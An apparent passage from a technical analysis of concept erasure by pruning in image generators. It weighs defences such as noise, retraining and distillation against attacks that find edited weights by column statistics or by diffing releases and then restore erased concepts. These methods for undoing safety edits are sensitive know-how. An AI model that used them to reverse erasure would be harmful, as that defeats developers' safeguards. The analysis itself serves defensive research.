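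Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a defence works and lack only the secret it protects. A test based on this assumption would let the attacker choose the best window for each noise level, and would report the number of edited weights found and the number of false alarms. It should also include noise with the same spread as the ordinary weights. If that spread is near 0.03 and the published levels are standard deviations, it falls between the two highest levels that Zhang and colleagues tried, one of which preserved the model while the other damaged it.

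### Evidence from whole columns

The formula is applied to each weight separately, but an attacker can also combine evidence from many weights. ConceptPrune's edits tend to cluster in certain columns, so an attacker could pool the evidence for each column across all rows. Comparing the rows with each other would probably reveal less, because the method applies the same percentage cut-off to every row.

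If the developer replaces 20% of the weights in a column of 1,000 with noise of spread 0.01, about 345 weights will be within 0.01 of zero. An untouched column would have about 261, with a standard deviation of 14, so a count of 345 is very unlikely by chance. An attacker who finds this column can put 20% into the formula instead of 5%. This raises the estimated share of weights in the original window of 0.001 that were edited from 14% to 43%.

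Even noise that exactly matched the ordinary spread of weights would not fully hide the edit, because ConceptPrune removes large weights and the noise seldom replaces them with equally large ones. Suppose pruning removed every weight above 0.06 in magnitude from a column, and the developer filled the gaps with noise that had the ordinary spread of 0.03. About 46 of every 1,000 weights in an ordinary column exceed 0.06 in magnitude, but only about two of every 1,000 in the edited column would. This shortage of large weights could reveal the column even if no single weight looked suspicious. To hide the shortage, the developer would have to fill those columns with larger numbers, which would add more error to the model.

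After finding a column, the attacker still has to find the edited weights in it. The attacker can't mark the whole column as missing, because completion can't recover an empty column. Marking only the small weights would include many that were never edited. Some of those mistakes might do no harm, since completion should tend to give small estimates for weights that were originally small, and the attack discards small estimates. Zhang and colleagues did not test how many mistakes in the mask the attack can tolerate.

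### Attackers who can compare models

Noise does not hide the edit locations from an attacker who subtracts the original model's weights from the edited ones, because a random number almost never equals the weight it replaced. The noise probably would not stop the attacker from identifying the erased concept either, since it hardly alters the weight difference that TRACER, the method from Deng and colleagues, analyses.

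A developer can also reveal the positions by publishing more than once. If two releases have the same concept pruned but different random noise in the pruned weights, they differ only at those weights, so comparing the files gives the exact mask. Publishing a version with zeros first and one with noise later also reveals the mask. To avoid this, the developer would have to reuse the same noise in every release, and even then the noise would not hide differences between releases with different concepts pruned.

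### Retraining after pruning

Other defences change the surviving weights to leave less useful information for an attacker who knows the edit locations. One is to continue training the model after pruning, and another is distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. The table compares these defences with noise. The entries for image generators are inferences except where Zhang and colleagues tested the defence.

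| Defence | Cost | Attacker with only the erased model | Attacker who also has the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in place of zeros | Almost none | Stopped Zhang and colleagues' attack, but not tested against an attacker known to have adapted | Not stopped |
| Retraining the surviving weights | Images, GPU time and a risk that the concept returns | Probably not stopped if training is short | Not stopped |
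| Distillation into a new model | Similar to training from scratch | Should stop estimation from surviving weights | Edit locations lost, but the original still draws the concept |
| Distillation into a partly noised copy | Less than training from scratch | Depends on how much of the old pattern remains | The original still draws the concept |

Retraining helps only if it changes the surviving weights enough to disrupt their shared patterns, and a short run may not. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, some erasure edits changed a matrix by only about one part in 10,000. Pruned weights remain fully visible if the developer keeps them at zero to protect the erasure. Even if the developer lets them change, they start at zero and may stay close to it, so an attacker could find them the same way they would find weak noise.

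The best available hint comes from *Scissorhands*. It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues attacked the finished models, but if they did, retraining the whole model did not prevent a recovery to 66% accuracy.

*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that further training can also bring an erased concept back, even if the new images are unrelated to it. In one example, a model regained its erased concept after training on randomly selected pictures of celebrities. The paper also analyses a simplified linear diffusion model to explain mathematically why this happens. A developer who prunes a model to remove churches and then trains it on other pictures to repair the damage would therefore need to check whether it can generate churches again.

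Erasure methods that use training to choose which weights to prune also reveal the edit locations. Yang and colleagues proposed a learned mask to make erasure more robust to adversarial prompts, but it leaves zeros that are as easy to find as ConceptPrune's, and the remaining weights keep their original values.

### Distillation into a new model

The strongest evidence for distillation comes from language models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests how quickly a model regains an unlearned ability when an attacker trains it on examples of that ability.

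Their first experiment shows that a model can learn to copy the outputs of one that lacks an ability and still retain that ability in its weights. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. A third model, which started from random weights, learned to copy the same outputs. Finally, they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the others, while the model that started from random weights learned at nearly the same pace as the oracle.

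A real developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues also tested teachers made by ordinary unlearning. They applied three unlearning methods to Korean and to multiplication and division, then distilled each resulting model into one with random starting weights. The students regained the ability more slowly than their teachers in every case, and sometimes about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Worse teachers produced less resistant students. In arithmetic, the least resistant student came from a teacher that kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

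Training a student with random starting weights to copy a pruned image generator's outputs should prevent recovery from edit locations. The student has no zeros from the pruning, and its weights do not correspond position by position to the original model's, so subtracting the original would show differences everywhere. But if the pruned model still draws some starfish, the student will learn to draw them too, because it can learn only from that model's behaviour.

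Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + a\,b\,N .$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $a$ controls how much of the old model to discard, and $b$ scales the noise. They then distil the unlearned model into this copy until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted tasks, or has trained on all the data once. Raising $a$ made the unwanted ability harder to recover but required more training, while changing $b$ mattered less. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

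Starting from a damaged copy of a pruned model could preserve the information an attacker needs. Lee and colleagues sometimes set $b$ to zero, so that the first step only shrinks the weights. The pruned weights then stay at exactly zero, and the surviving weights keep their signs. Completion would give the same signs as before, because multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its patterns. Protection would then depend entirely on how far later training moves the weights. Adding noise makes the copy less regular, but the pruned weights would still start out smaller than most others. Lee and colleagues did not test pruned models or attacks that estimate missing weights, so a developer could not assume that settings chosen to slow retraining also block the attack by Zhang and colleagues.

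UNDO's results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model with about two billion parameters. Lee and colleagues applied the method with $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0$ to suppress hazardous knowledge. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on a broad test of general knowledge was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and performance. They suspect that they trained for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did.

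They argue that distillation adds little extra work for a developer who already plans to distil a model to make it cheaper to run, because the developer only has to unlearn the concept first. For anyone else, distillation gives up the main attraction of pruning. If the ratio from small language models carried over, distillation would take 90,000 GPU hours even at 60% of the 150,000 spent on retraining Stable Diffusion 2.0. A distilled model that had completely lost the concept of a church would also be no harder to teach than a model that had never seen one, so an attacker with pictures of churches could still train it to draw them.
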